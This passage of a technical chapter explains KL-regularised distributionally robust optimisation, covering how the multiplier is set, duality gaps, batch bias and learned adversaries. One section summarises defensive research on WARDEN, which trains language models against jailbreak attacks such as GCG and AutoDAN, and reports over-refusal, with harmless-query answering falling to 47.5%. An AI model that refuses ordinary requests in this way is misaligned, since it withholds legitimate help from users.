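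If the tilted distribution at some $\lambda$ has a divergence of exactly $\varepsilon$, it is within the budget and its expected loss is $F(\lambda)+\lambda\varepsilon$. This equals the upper bound, so no other distribution within the budget has a higher expected loss.

For the earlier example of three equally likely losses 0, 1 and 4, with a budget of 0.1, a multiplier of $\lambda=10$ gives a bound of $1+1.81=2.81$, and $\lambda=1$ gives $0.1+2.97=3.07$. The bound is lowest at $\lambda\approx3.92$, where it is 2.445 and the tilted distribution's divergence equals the budget.

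Sometimes the budget is larger than the adversary can use. Putting all the probability on the loss of 4 takes a divergence of $\log3\approx1.10$, so a budget of 2 leaves 0.90 unspent. The matching price is then zero, and the log-sum-exp loss at $\lambda=0$ is the largest loss. Either the adversary spends the whole budget or the price is zero, a condition called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda\,\big(\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p_0)\big)=0.$$

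*Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) solves the adversary's problem by considering two cases, one where the budget is slack and the multiplier is zero, and one where the budget is tight.

Finding $\lambda$ is easy because the bound is convex in $\lambda$. For any single $q$, expected loss minus $\lambda$ times the divergence is a straight line in $\lambda$. $F$ is the highest of all these lines at each point, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. The slope of the bound is

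$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\big[\lambda\varepsilon+F(\lambda)\big]=\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(q^*_\lambda\|p_0).$$

$\lambda$ is too low if the tilted distribution's KL divergence exceeds the budget, and too high if the divergence is below it. Bisection tests the middle of an interval, keeps the half that contains the correct $\lambda$, and repeats. It needs only the list of losses and no further pass through the network.

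### A fixed price gives a changing adversary

At $\lambda=1$ the losses 0, 1 and 4 give a divergence of 0.82. Suppose training then shrinks every loss by the same factor.

| Losses | KL at $\lambda=1$ | Probability of the worst case at $\lambda=1$ | Price matching a budget of 0.82 | Probability of the worst case under that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0, 0.5, 2 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
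| 0, 0.25, 1 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

With a fixed multiplier, the adversary weakens as the model improves, and training drifts back towards minimising the average loss. This may suit someone who cares about the absolute size of losses, since there is little point in guarding against differences between losses once they are tiny. With a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead, the adversary stays as strong as before. This suits a defender who expects the test data to differ from the training data by some amount, because that amount does not depend on how well the model is doing. However, late in training the highest losses may belong to mislabelled examples, and the adversary will still concentrate on them.

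### Four ways to set the multiplier

The simplest choice is a constant multiplier. This relies on the losses keeping roughly the same scale throughout training and on finding a good value, usually by training once per candidate. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) tuned an earlier method this way, trying values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for $\lambda$.

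Sometimes a constant stands in for a budget. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, start from a KL budget for each prompt, then hold the multiplier fixed during the update and drop the term $\lambda\varepsilon$ because it does not depend on $\theta$. That is correct while $\lambda$ is constant, but the $\lambda$ that matches a given $\varepsilon$ changes with the losses, so the original budget stops holding as the model moves. (Their reweighting favours pairs of answers that the model already ranks as intended, so it is not adversarial, but the substitution works the same way.)

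Gradient descent can also learn $\lambda$ together with the model. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, treat $(\theta,\lambda)$ as a single variable and minimise

$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i(\theta)/\lambda}\Big)+(\lambda-\lambda_0)\varepsilon,\qquad\lambda\ge\lambda_0.$$

The small floor $\lambda_0$ keeps the objective smooth. For bounded losses, one can also derive an upper limit on $\lambda$, which the convergence proof requires. Training minimises the same objective over both $\theta$ and $\lambda$, so the two do not conflict.

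A learned $\lambda$ can still be slow to correct when it is far too high. The tilted distribution is then close to $p_0$ and its divergence is close to zero, so the slope is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent lowers $\lambda$ by at most 0.0001 per step, so a drop from 5 to 4 takes at least 10,000 steps. When $\lambda$ is far too low, the slope can be much steeper, so $\lambda$ recovers faster.

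Oscillation becomes a risk when the adversary is a network that learns by gradient steps, because the adversary then raises the payoff while $\lambda$ lowers it. The same conflict arises when a multiplier enforces a constraint on a model, as in safe reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint and warns that this kind of learning can oscillate. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain that this happens because the multiplier is a running total of past violations under gradient updates. If the adversary has exceeded its KL budget for a long time, $\lambda$ is therefore very high and stays high for a while after the adversary has returned to the budget, which pushes the adversary too far towards $p_0$. Then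 $\lambda$ falls too far and the cycle can start again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) derives equations for the two coupled updates that have the form of a forced oscillator, such as a spring driven by an outside force.

Control engineers have a standard remedy, which is to respond to the current error as well as to the total. With $e_t=\mathrm{KL}(q_t\|p_0)-\varepsilon$, the update becomes

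$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\Big\{0,\;\lambda_0+k_p\,e_t+k_i\sum_{s\le t}e_s\Big\},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is now the starting value and $k_p$ and $k_i$ are constants. As soon as the adversary returns to its budget, the middle term vanishes and $\lambda$ drops. Sohrabi and colleagues use a smoothed version of $e_t$ in that term. They tested it on a linear classifier with strict margins, after tuning every competing method, and only their version reached the correct multipliers. The usual momentum methods oscillated.

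A third option is to solve for $\lambda$ at every training step by bisection. This removes the lag but requires the exact tilted distribution, so it works for a list of training examples and not for an adversary network. In practice the list is one random batch, and the budget applies within that batch. The adversary cannot move probability from a batch of easy examples to a batch of hard ones, so it is weaker than one with the same budget over the whole training set.

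Finally, $\lambda$ can follow a schedule. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) starts with the plain average and increases the tilt linearly, so training begins with an easier and more stable objective. With 5,000 measurements, this generally gave better final solutions than a constant tilt when the final tilt was moderate or strong. The task was quantum optimisation, so the result is only indirect evidence for neural networks. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) lowers a KL coefficient in proportion to the learning rate, but that coefficient restrains the model, not an adversary. Reinforcement-learning methods can also schedule the temperature of a control adversary, and the KL coefficient of an attacking language model is the same kind of multiplier. Setting a schedule means assuming in advance how quickly the losses will change.

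### WARDEN, a test on language models

The method of Zhang and colleagues, which reweights harmful prompts during adversarial training, is called WARDEN. It combines a budget with a price $\kappa$ that the adversary pays even within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\ell/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The tilt uses $\lambda+\kappa$, so the effective multiplier can never fall below $\kappa$. Qi and colleagues use the same objective but write the floor differently. Bisection uses a slope formula that divides by $\lambda+\kappa$, which would be zero at $\lambda=0$ without $\kappa$.

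Zhang and colleagues added this reweighting to existing training methods on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of these methods, CAT, also trains on harmless conversations, while another, CAPO, uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original version. The researchers tested the models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They posed the requests directly, with human-written jailbreaks, and with two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table gives, in percent, the average success rate over these four attacks and the share of 40 harmless queries that the model answered.

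| Model and base method | Attack success, no reweighting | Learned $\lambda$ | Solved $\lambda$ | Harmless answers, no reweighting | Learned $\lambda$ | Solved $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
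| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |

A third base method, MixAT, combines shifted prompt representations with rewritten prompts. With a learned $\lambda$, the success rate of attacks against MixAT-trained models fell from 1.3% to zero on Zephyr-7B and from 3.1% to 1.3% on Llama-3-8B.

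Zhang and colleagues compared ways of setting $\lambda$ in a separate experiment on Mistral-7B with CAPO. The average attack success rate was 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% with $\lambda$ learned from a starting value of 5, and 20.6% with $\lambda$ solved at each step. They report that the solved $\lambda$ quickly moved to small values while the learned one changed gradually, as expected from the shallow slope.

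Oddly, the fixed $\lambda$ did worse than no reweighting, at 44.1%. If 5 was too high a value for $\lambda$, as the fall in the solved $\lambda$ suggests, the fixed variant should have behaved much like the plain average. A gap of nine points between two similar adversaries suggests that chance alone can move these averages by that much. If so, the improvement from the learned $\lambda$ is too small to be convincing, unlike the 24-point improvement from the solved $\lambda$. With CAT as the base method, however, the learned $\lambda$ gave a lower attack success rate than the solved $\lambda$ on three of the four models.

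Over-refusal is worse on Zephyr-7B than on Llama-3-8B. With CAPO, solving for $\lambda$ reduced attack success by about ten points, but the share of harmless queries answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than three points, so the model had mostly kept its knowledge but become too ready to refuse. CAPO trains on no harmless conversations that could counteract this. With a learned $\lambda$, Zephyr-7B also became more vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks, whose success rate rose from 13% to 24%.

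On Mistral-7B with CAPO and a solved $\lambda$, robustness was best with a budget near $\varepsilon=0.1$ and got worse with larger budgets, probably because the adversary then concentrated on a few prompts. If half the prompts in a batch share the same high loss and the other half share the same low loss, a budget of 0.1 lets the adversary raise the total probability of the high-loss half from 50% to 72%. The final budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, so the budget still needs tuning for each model and method.

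### When price and budget stop being equivalent

Zhang and colleagues prove that penalising the KL divergence and limiting it give the same value if the adversary can choose any distribution over the training examples. The proof relies on mixing distributions, but a neural network that generates attacks can produce only some distributions, and it may not be able to produce a mixture of two of them.

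Suppose an adversary network can produce three distributions. A has a divergence of 0 and an expected loss of 1, B has a divergence of 1 and a loss of 1.4, and C has a divergence of 2 and a loss of 4. With a budget of 1 the best choice is B, at 1.4. With a price above 1.5 the adversary chooses A, and with a price below 1.5 it chooses C. No price makes it choose B. The lowest bound from the formula is

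$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda+\max(1,\;1.4-\lambda,\;4-2\lambda)\big\}=2.5,$$

at $\lambda=1.5$. The difference of 1.1 between 2.5 and 1.4 is a duality gap. A learned $\lambda$ would also have nowhere to settle, since the adversary underspends on one side of 1.5 and overspends on the other. If the adversary could toss a coin between A and C, it would get a loss of 2.5 with a divergence of at most 1, and the gap would close.

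Most theory on this gap concerns constraints on the model rather than on an adversary, but the cause is the same. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) notes that the gap disappears when the set of functions the network can represent is convex. For richer networks where this set is still not convex, *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) bounds the gap by a product of the network's approximation error, the sensitivity of the losses and a term that grows with the multipliers. A more expressive network should therefore have a smaller gap. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) points out that more data does not reduce the gap. The gap also arises in *LORE* (2025), which trains robust image encoders and uses a network as the multiplier, with a separate value for each image.

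*AL-CoLe* (2025) studies a remedy called the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual multiplier term, and proves that the gap disappears under mild conditions. In the example, suppose the adversary's score falls by 1.5 for each unit of divergence above the budget, rises by 1.5 for each unit below it, and also falls by twice the squared distance from the budget. Then A and C each score 0.5 and B scores 1.4, so the adversary chooses B.

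A milder mismatch between budgets and multipliers remains even when the adversary can choose any distribution. If a pair $(\theta,\lambda)$ with $\lambda>0$ minimises the budget objective, then $\theta$ also minimises the log-sum-exp loss at that $\lambda$. When the losses are convex in $\theta$, every minimiser of the log-sum-exp loss at a fixed $\lambda>0$ is also a solution for some budget. This can fail for a neural network, because the lowest achievable log-sum-exp loss need not be convex in $\lambda$, and some values of $\lambda$ may then correspond to no budget.

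### Fixing a tolerable loss

Robust satisficing avoids choosing either $\lambda$ or $\varepsilon$. The user names a tolerable loss $\tau$, somewhat above the best achievable average, and solves for the multiplier. Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, minimise $\lambda$ over both $\lambda$ and $\theta$, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\theta,z)]\le\tau+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)\quad\text{for every }q.$$

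The multiplier now measures fragility, the rate at which the guarantee weakens as the data shift, so lower is better. The condition holds for every $q$ exactly when the log-sum-exp loss at $\lambda$ is at most $\tau$. For a model with losses 0, 1 and 4 and a tolerance of 2.05, the smallest multiplier that meets the condition is $\lambda\approx3.95$. A model with a loss of 1.9 in every case has a higher average loss, 1.9 instead of 1.67, but it ranks higher under robust satisficing because its fragility is zero. At a tolerance of 1.8, this second model would not qualify because its average loss exceeds the tolerance.

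To solve the problem, Yan and colleagues fix $\lambda$, train the model to minimise $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{(\ell-\tau)/\lambda}]$ and check whether the result is at most 1. If it is, they lower $\lambda$, and otherwise they raise it. This objective has no logarithm outside the average, so gradients from small batches are unbiased, unlike those of the log-sum-exp loss. When the check passes, Markov's inequality also guarantees that the share of training examples with a loss above $\tau+a$ is at most $e^{-a/\lambda}$. However, each check requires solving a new training problem, and with a neural network a failed check may only mean that the optimiser did not find a good solution. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses the same approach for classifiers and shows that the problem is convex if the loss is convex in the model's parameters.

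Yan and colleagues tested a version in which the adversary reweights classes of images. On a CIFAR-10 training set whose largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, average accuracy rose from 52% to 62%, and accuracy on the worst class rose from 15% to 50%. On an equally skewed version of CIFAR-100, the average rose only from 25% to 28%, and accuracy on the worst class stayed at zero.

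Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, use the idea to combine the predictions of eight language models, with an adversary that changes how common each class is. They replace bisection with a series for $\lambda$. Its first term follows from the variance approximation for a weak adversary:

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(\ell)}{2\,(\tau-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\ell])}.$$

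With losses 0, 1 and 4 and a tolerance of 2.05, this gives 3.8, close to the exact 3.95. When every test movie review came from the hardest of five sentiment classes, the ensemble was 36.3% accurate. Group DRO, which minimises the worst loss over groups, reached 32.5%, the method of Yan and colleagues reached 28.8%, and ordinary training reached 28.3%. On news headlines from later years, the ensemble beat the next-best methods by only 0.2 points in the worst year.

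A tolerable loss is easier to explain than a KL divergence, but someone still has to choose it. On the movie reviews, the ensemble outperformed Group DRO under severe shift only when $\tau$ exceeded about 0.75, and its accuracy peaked near 0.9. Larger tolerances reduced accuracy on unshifted data.

### Over-conservatism and rare events

An adversary can also be too strong, which makes decisions needlessly cautious. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, found this in power-system planning, where a planner chooses how much wind, solar and storage capacity to build. Their adversary had a Wasserstein budget, which limits how much probability moves and how far. In a small example, it raised the probability of an extreme event from 1% to 8.5%. This shift is small enough in absolute terms to fit within the budget, but it makes the planner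 prepare as if the event were more than eight times as likely.

The remedy was to budget a weighted sum of the two measures,

$$(1-\beta)\,W(q,p_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)\le\rho,$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The KL term penalises large relative changes. With $\beta=0.97$ and the same $\rho$, the probability of the extreme event rose only to 4.8%. In a larger test, on a network with five nodes, the probability of a severe shortage of wind and sun was 2.2% in the data. The worst-case distribution raised it to 15.0% under the Wasserstein budget and to 7.5% under the combined one. The combined budget led to half as much energy storage and reduced costs on ordinary test days by 8.5%. Unmet demand on extreme days was almost unchanged, at 165 megawatt-hours a day instead of 166, which is good evidence that the extra storage was unnecessary in this system. On a network with 118 nodes,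 solving the combined problem took about an hour instead of 22 minutes.

A KL term does not prevent over-conservatism if the budget is large. With a pure KL budget of 0.1, an adversary can still raise the probability of a 1% event to 8%. Shen and colleagues therefore set their budget from the data. They resample the scenarios many times, measure how far each new sample lies from the reference distribution, and use the distance that 95% of the samples stay within. A KL budget can also be calculated from a formula, because with $n$ examples in $K$ categories, $2n$ times the divergence between the true and observed frequencies approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. With 1,000 examples in ten categories, this gives a 95% budget of about 0.0085. WARDEN's best budget on Mistral-7B, 0.1, would be about twelve times what sampling error alone could justify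 there, so it makes sense only if the defender expects the distribution itself to change.

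## An adversary that reweights or generates training data

In the simplest version of the game, the adversary chooses one probability for each training example. In a batch of $n$ examples with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the example weights are

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\ell_j/\lambda}},$$

and the model takes a gradient step on $\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$ with the weights held constant.

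Programs usually subtract the largest loss in the batch from every loss before exponentiating, which prevents overflow without changing the weights. With $\lambda=0.01$, a loss of 10 would otherwise give $e^{1000}$, which is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### Why small batches weaken the adversary

The bias of small batches, mentioned earlier, arises because each training step follows the gradient of the batch's own log-sum-exp loss,

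$$\hat F_n=\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big).$$

The average inside the logarithm is correct in expectation, but the logarithm is concave, so a batch whose average is too low pulls the result down by more than an equally large error in the other direction pushes it up. For large batches the resulting shortfall is approximately

$$F-\mathbb{E}[\hat F_n]\approx\frac{\lambda}{2n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(e^{\ell/\lambda})}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]\big)^2}.$$

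Take again three equally likely losses of 0, 1 and 4, with $\lambda=1$, and draw batches at random with replacement.

| Batch size | Average of $\hat F_n$ | Average weight on the loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.18 | 54% |
| 10 | 2.86 | 90% |
| Whole distribution | 2.97 | 94% |

Four in nine batches of two contain no example with a loss of 4, and in those batches the adversary has to put all its probability on easy examples. The problem is worse for rare groups. A batch of 64 has no examples from a 1% group 53% of the time. If the high-loss examples make up a small share $p$ of the data and dominate the average, the shortfall is about $\lambda/(2np)$, so the batch size $n$ has to be much larger than $1/p$.

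Levy and colleagues prove that the shortfall is never negative for a large family of penalties that includes KL. If the losses are spread over their range without gaps, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, however strong the adversary is. In their experiments, which trained only the last layer of a network, batches of 50 to 5,000 all needed about the same total computation, which was 9 to 36 times less than processing the whole training set at each step. Batches of 10 were sometimes too small. On a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits, training with them never came within 2% of the best training loss.

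They also tried a nearly unbiased estimate called multilevel Monte Carlo. It mostly uses small batches but occasionally draws a much larger one to measure the error in the small-batch gradient. Because these large batches are rare, it scales up the corrections they provide. This method is better in theory, but the scaled-up corrections made the gradients so noisy that ordinary batches of a well-chosen size trained faster.

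### Remembering earlier losses

A running normaliser deals with the bias without larger batches. It replaces the sum in the denominator of $w_i$ with $n$ times the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ over the last $k$ batches. In the example this average is about 19.4, so a batch with losses 0 and 1 gets a total weight of 0.10, while a batch with two losses of 4 gets 2.81. This lets the adversary move probability from easy batches to hard ones. The window $k$ must be large enough for the average to include rare high losses, but small enough to exclude losses that the model has since reduced.

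In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) instead keep a table with the most recent loss of every training example. They apply the tilt to the whole table and draw each batch from the resulting probabilities, so hard examples appear more often. Because the recorded losses are out of date, an optional correction multiplies each example's gradient by $e^{(\text{new loss}-\text{old loss})/\lambda}$, within fixed limits. For 268 brain scans, the table took 2,144 bytes and lengthened each training step by about 0.006%.

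On MNIST digits with 99% of the training threes removed, this sampling with $\lambda=0.1$ raised accuracy on threes by more than 15 percentage points. The brain-scan task was to outline parts of tumours, and the Dice score measured overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 100. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a standard optimiser with momentum, the mean score for the hardest tumour part rose from 73.0 to 74.5, and the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores, fell from 15.6 to 13.8. These are modest gains on 125 test cases, but the interquartile range also fell by about two points for a second tumour part and with a second optimiser.

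An adversary that samples from a table of recorded losses can miss examples that the model has forgotten. At $\lambda=0.01$, an example whose recorded loss is 0.1 below another's is 22,000 times less likely to enter a batch. If the model gets worse on that example, its recorded loss may stay out of date for a long time. With $\lambda=0.001$, mean and median scores fell below those of ordinary training, although an adversary this strong could do harm even with up-to-date losses.

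### A language model as the adversary

An adversary with one weight per example adjusts each weight only in response to that example's loss, so it cannot use what hard examples have in common. A neural network that assigns the probabilities tends to give similar examples similar probabilities, so it is better suited to raising the probability of a whole group.

Michel, working with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Graham Neubig, used a small language model for this purpose and called the method parametric DRO. The adversary gives a probability $q_\psi(z)$ to each labelled sentence $z$, where $\psi$ stands for the adversary's own network weights. Before the game starts, it learns to imitate the training data, and a frozen copy $q_{\psi_0}$ serves as the reference. The obvious next step would be to let the adversary write sentences and train the model on them. But a poor adversary would write nonsense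 or attach wrong labels, and the model would learn from those. The method therefore uses only real training examples and weights each by an importance ratio:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\left[\frac{q_\psi(z)}{q_{\psi_0}(z)}\,\ell(\theta,z)\right].$$

The ratio starts at 1 for every example, so the first step is ordinary training. In this game the adversary only reweights examples, although it could generate text.

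Training the adversary is harder. Projecting a language model back into a KL budget after each step would be a difficult optimisation problem in itself, so Michel uses a fixed $\lambda$ instead. From the identity for the adversary's payoff, the best $q_\psi$ is then the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)$, where $q^*$ is the tilted distribution. Computing the gradient of this divergence means sampling from $q_\psi$, which makes it very noisy, and also requires the true probability of each sentence under $p_0$, which nobody knows. Michel therefore reverses the arguments and minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$. After dropping terms that do not depend on $\psi$, this amounts to minimising

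$$-\frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta,z)/\lambda}\,\log q_\psi(z)\Big],\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

This is ordinary language-model training with more weight on high-loss sentences. It needs only training examples, and a running normaliser over five or ten batches estimates $Z$.

If the adversary could represent $q^*$ exactly, both directions of the KL divergence would have the same optimum, but otherwise the optima differ. Suppose $q^*$ has two separate clusters and the adversary can only produce a single bell curve. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)$ tends to put the curve on one cluster, because this direction heavily penalises probability in the empty space between them. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$ stretches the curve over both, because it heavily penalises missing a cluster. The reversed objective therefore makes the attack somewhat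 less accurate. The adversary also stops maximising the quantity that the model minimises, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Michel tested this trade on 10,000 points in a plane, split into two groups that needed different dividing lines, one group 50 times as large as the other. The model was a linear classifier that could not fit both groups. The adversary was a bell curve with a movable centre. The table gives accuracies in percent over ten runs, with standard deviations.

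| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 49.8 ± 0.1 |
| Adversary without a KL limit | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 49.9 ± 0.1 |
| Adversary with a KL limit | 76.6 ± 9.9 | 58.4 ± 9.3 |
| Adversary with the reversed KL | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 64.3 ± 1.3 |

Without a limit on the adversary, training diverged every time. The KL limit prevented this, but results varied greatly between runs. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence improved results by six points and cut the standard deviation for the worst group to a seventh. The lower variance matters more in practice because it reduces the need to train several models to get a good one.

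### Results on film reviews and tweets

In the first realistic test, the model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Michel put "so ," in front of 95% of the negative training sentences and 5% of the positive ones. A model can then do well on average by looking for this marker, but it fails on sentences that break the pattern. Two other tests used tweets that people had labelled as hateful, abusive or harmless, with 25,000 tweets in one dataset and 100,000 in the other. These tweets were grouped by both their label and their variety of English, which an automatic classifier had guessed. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

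| Training | Reviews, average | Reviews, worst group | 25,000 tweets, worst group | 100,000 tweets, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 2.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 |
| KL adversary with one weight per example | 92.5 | 28.1 | 54.1 | 17.5 |
| Language-model adversary | 84.2 | 35.0 | 69.1 | 30.3 |
| Adversary that knows the groups | 77.9 | 67.7 | 74.5 | 55.2 |

The language-model adversary did best among the methods that did not use group information. Its advantage on the smaller tweet dataset is large and consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The standard deviation is 9 points on the reviews and 10 on the larger tweet dataset, so its lead over the simpler KL adversary on the reviews could be chance.

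Michel repeated the review experiment with a weaker adversary, a smaller, older type of language model whose perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was more than four times as high. The weaker adversary did no worse, giving a worst-group accuracy of 43.7%. The importance ratio probably explains why an adversary that generates poor text can still be useful, since the model never has to learn from that text.

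Choosing when to stop training mattered about as much as the adversary. Worst-group accuracy rises and falls during training, and the usual practice of keeping the model with the lowest average validation error led to a worst-group accuracy of 0% on the reviews. Michel instead saved the adversary after every pass through the data, evaluated each candidate model against all the saved adversaries on the validation set, and kept the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Michel excluded adversaries with an estimated KL divergence above $\log 10$, the divergence of an adversary that concentrates evenly on a tenth of the data. This raised worst-group accuracy on the validation set to 32%. Selecting by the true groups would have given 51%, so the same training runs had produced much better models than the ones this procedure selected.

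Results on the larger tweet dataset also depend heavily on how the model is selected. When Michel used group labels on the validation set to choose the model, ordinary training reached 34.1% in the worst group, more than the 30.3% that the language-model adversary reached without such labels. With the labels, the adversary's result rose to 47.6%. Anyone who can label groups in a small validation set should therefore do that first.

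### Learning the ratio directly

The importance ratio is the only thing the model ever receives from the adversary, so a full language model is more than the method needs. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replace it with a network that reads an example and its label and returns a single score $f_\psi(z)$. Within each batch, the example weights are

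$$w_i=\frac{e^{f_\psi(z_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{f_\psi(z_j)}}.$$

Without the denominator, the adversary could raise the payoff by increasing every weight. The adversary takes a gradient step to raise $\sum_i w_i\ell_i-\lambda\sum_i w_i\log w_i$ at the same time as the model takes a step to lower $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$. The method uses no reversed KL or running normaliser, and $\lambda$ is the only new setting to tune. It also works for images, where language-model-style generators had been too slow.

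On the film reviews, worst-group accuracy rose to 50.7%, and average accuracy (86.6%) was higher than with the language-model adversary. On the larger tweet dataset, worst-group accuracy was 53.5%, almost as high as with known groups. The results on photographs were more mixed. For hair colour in celebrity portraits, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training set, worst-group accuracy was 55.8% with the learned ratio, 43.3% with the KL adversary that has one weight per example, and 89.2% with known groups. For birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, the learned ratio was only about one point better than the simpler KL adversary.

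Normalising within a batch reintroduces the bias, so Michel and colleagues varied the batch size on the reviews. Worst-group accuracy was about 38% with batches of 4 or 8 and between 42% and 44% with batches of 16 to 128. Small batches reduced accuracy only slightly here, perhaps because the 5% of sentences that break the pattern are not very rare.

The learned ratio's success is surprising. If the network could give any score to any example, the optimal score would be $f_\psi=\ell/\lambda$ plus a constant, and the weights would be exactly those of the simpler KL adversary that it outperforms. Michel and colleagues suspected that the learned ratio works better because the network never reaches this optimum. They tested this on a small problem with two groups by letting the adversary take several gradient steps per model step. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of adversary steps rose,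 and it fell more with larger adversaries.

Solving the adversary's problem more accurately gave a less robust model, which the minimax formula does not predict. The worst distribution within a KL budget concentrates on whichever examples have the highest losses, while the defender cares about coherent groups. A limited adversary that has to generalise represents such groups better, and the benefit comes at least as much from the limits of the network as from the game.

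### A distribution over perturbations of one input

Reweighting cannot produce an input that the training set lacks. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, let the adversary alter images instead, as in standard adversarial training, but choose a distribution of perturbations for each image where PGD finds a single one. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the adversary solves

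$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]+\lambda H(q),$$

where $H(q)=-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out $q$ is. This is the KL-regularised game with a uniform reference distribution. If $u$ is uniform over the allowed perturbations and $V$ is the volume of the allowed region, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)=\log V-H(q)$, so the two objectives differ only by the constant $\lambda\log V$.

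The exact best response is again proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. But a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, and nobody can average over all perturbations of so many numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to a simple family. For each pixel value, the adversary chooses a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the perturbation is

$$\delta=r\tanh(\mu+\sigma\xi),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

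The function $\tanh$ keeps the perturbation between $-r$ and $r$. Only $\xi$ is random, so the loss can be differentiated with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the adversary can improve them by gradient ascent. With five samples per step, this took about five times as long as PGD with the same number of steps. Two faster versions train a generator network that takes the image as input. In one, the network outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and in the other, it also takes random numbers and outputs the perturbation itself.

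Dong and colleagues' 2020 results were slightly better than those of standard adversarial training. They counted a CIFAR-10 image as correct only if the model withstood every attack in a set. Training against the distribution gave 50.6% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for training against PGD, and both gave 87% on unaltered images. The faster versions reached 50.0% and 49.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 24.5% to 27.1%. A network trained only against the single-step fast gradient sign method overfit to that attack and classified only 0.01% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the full set.

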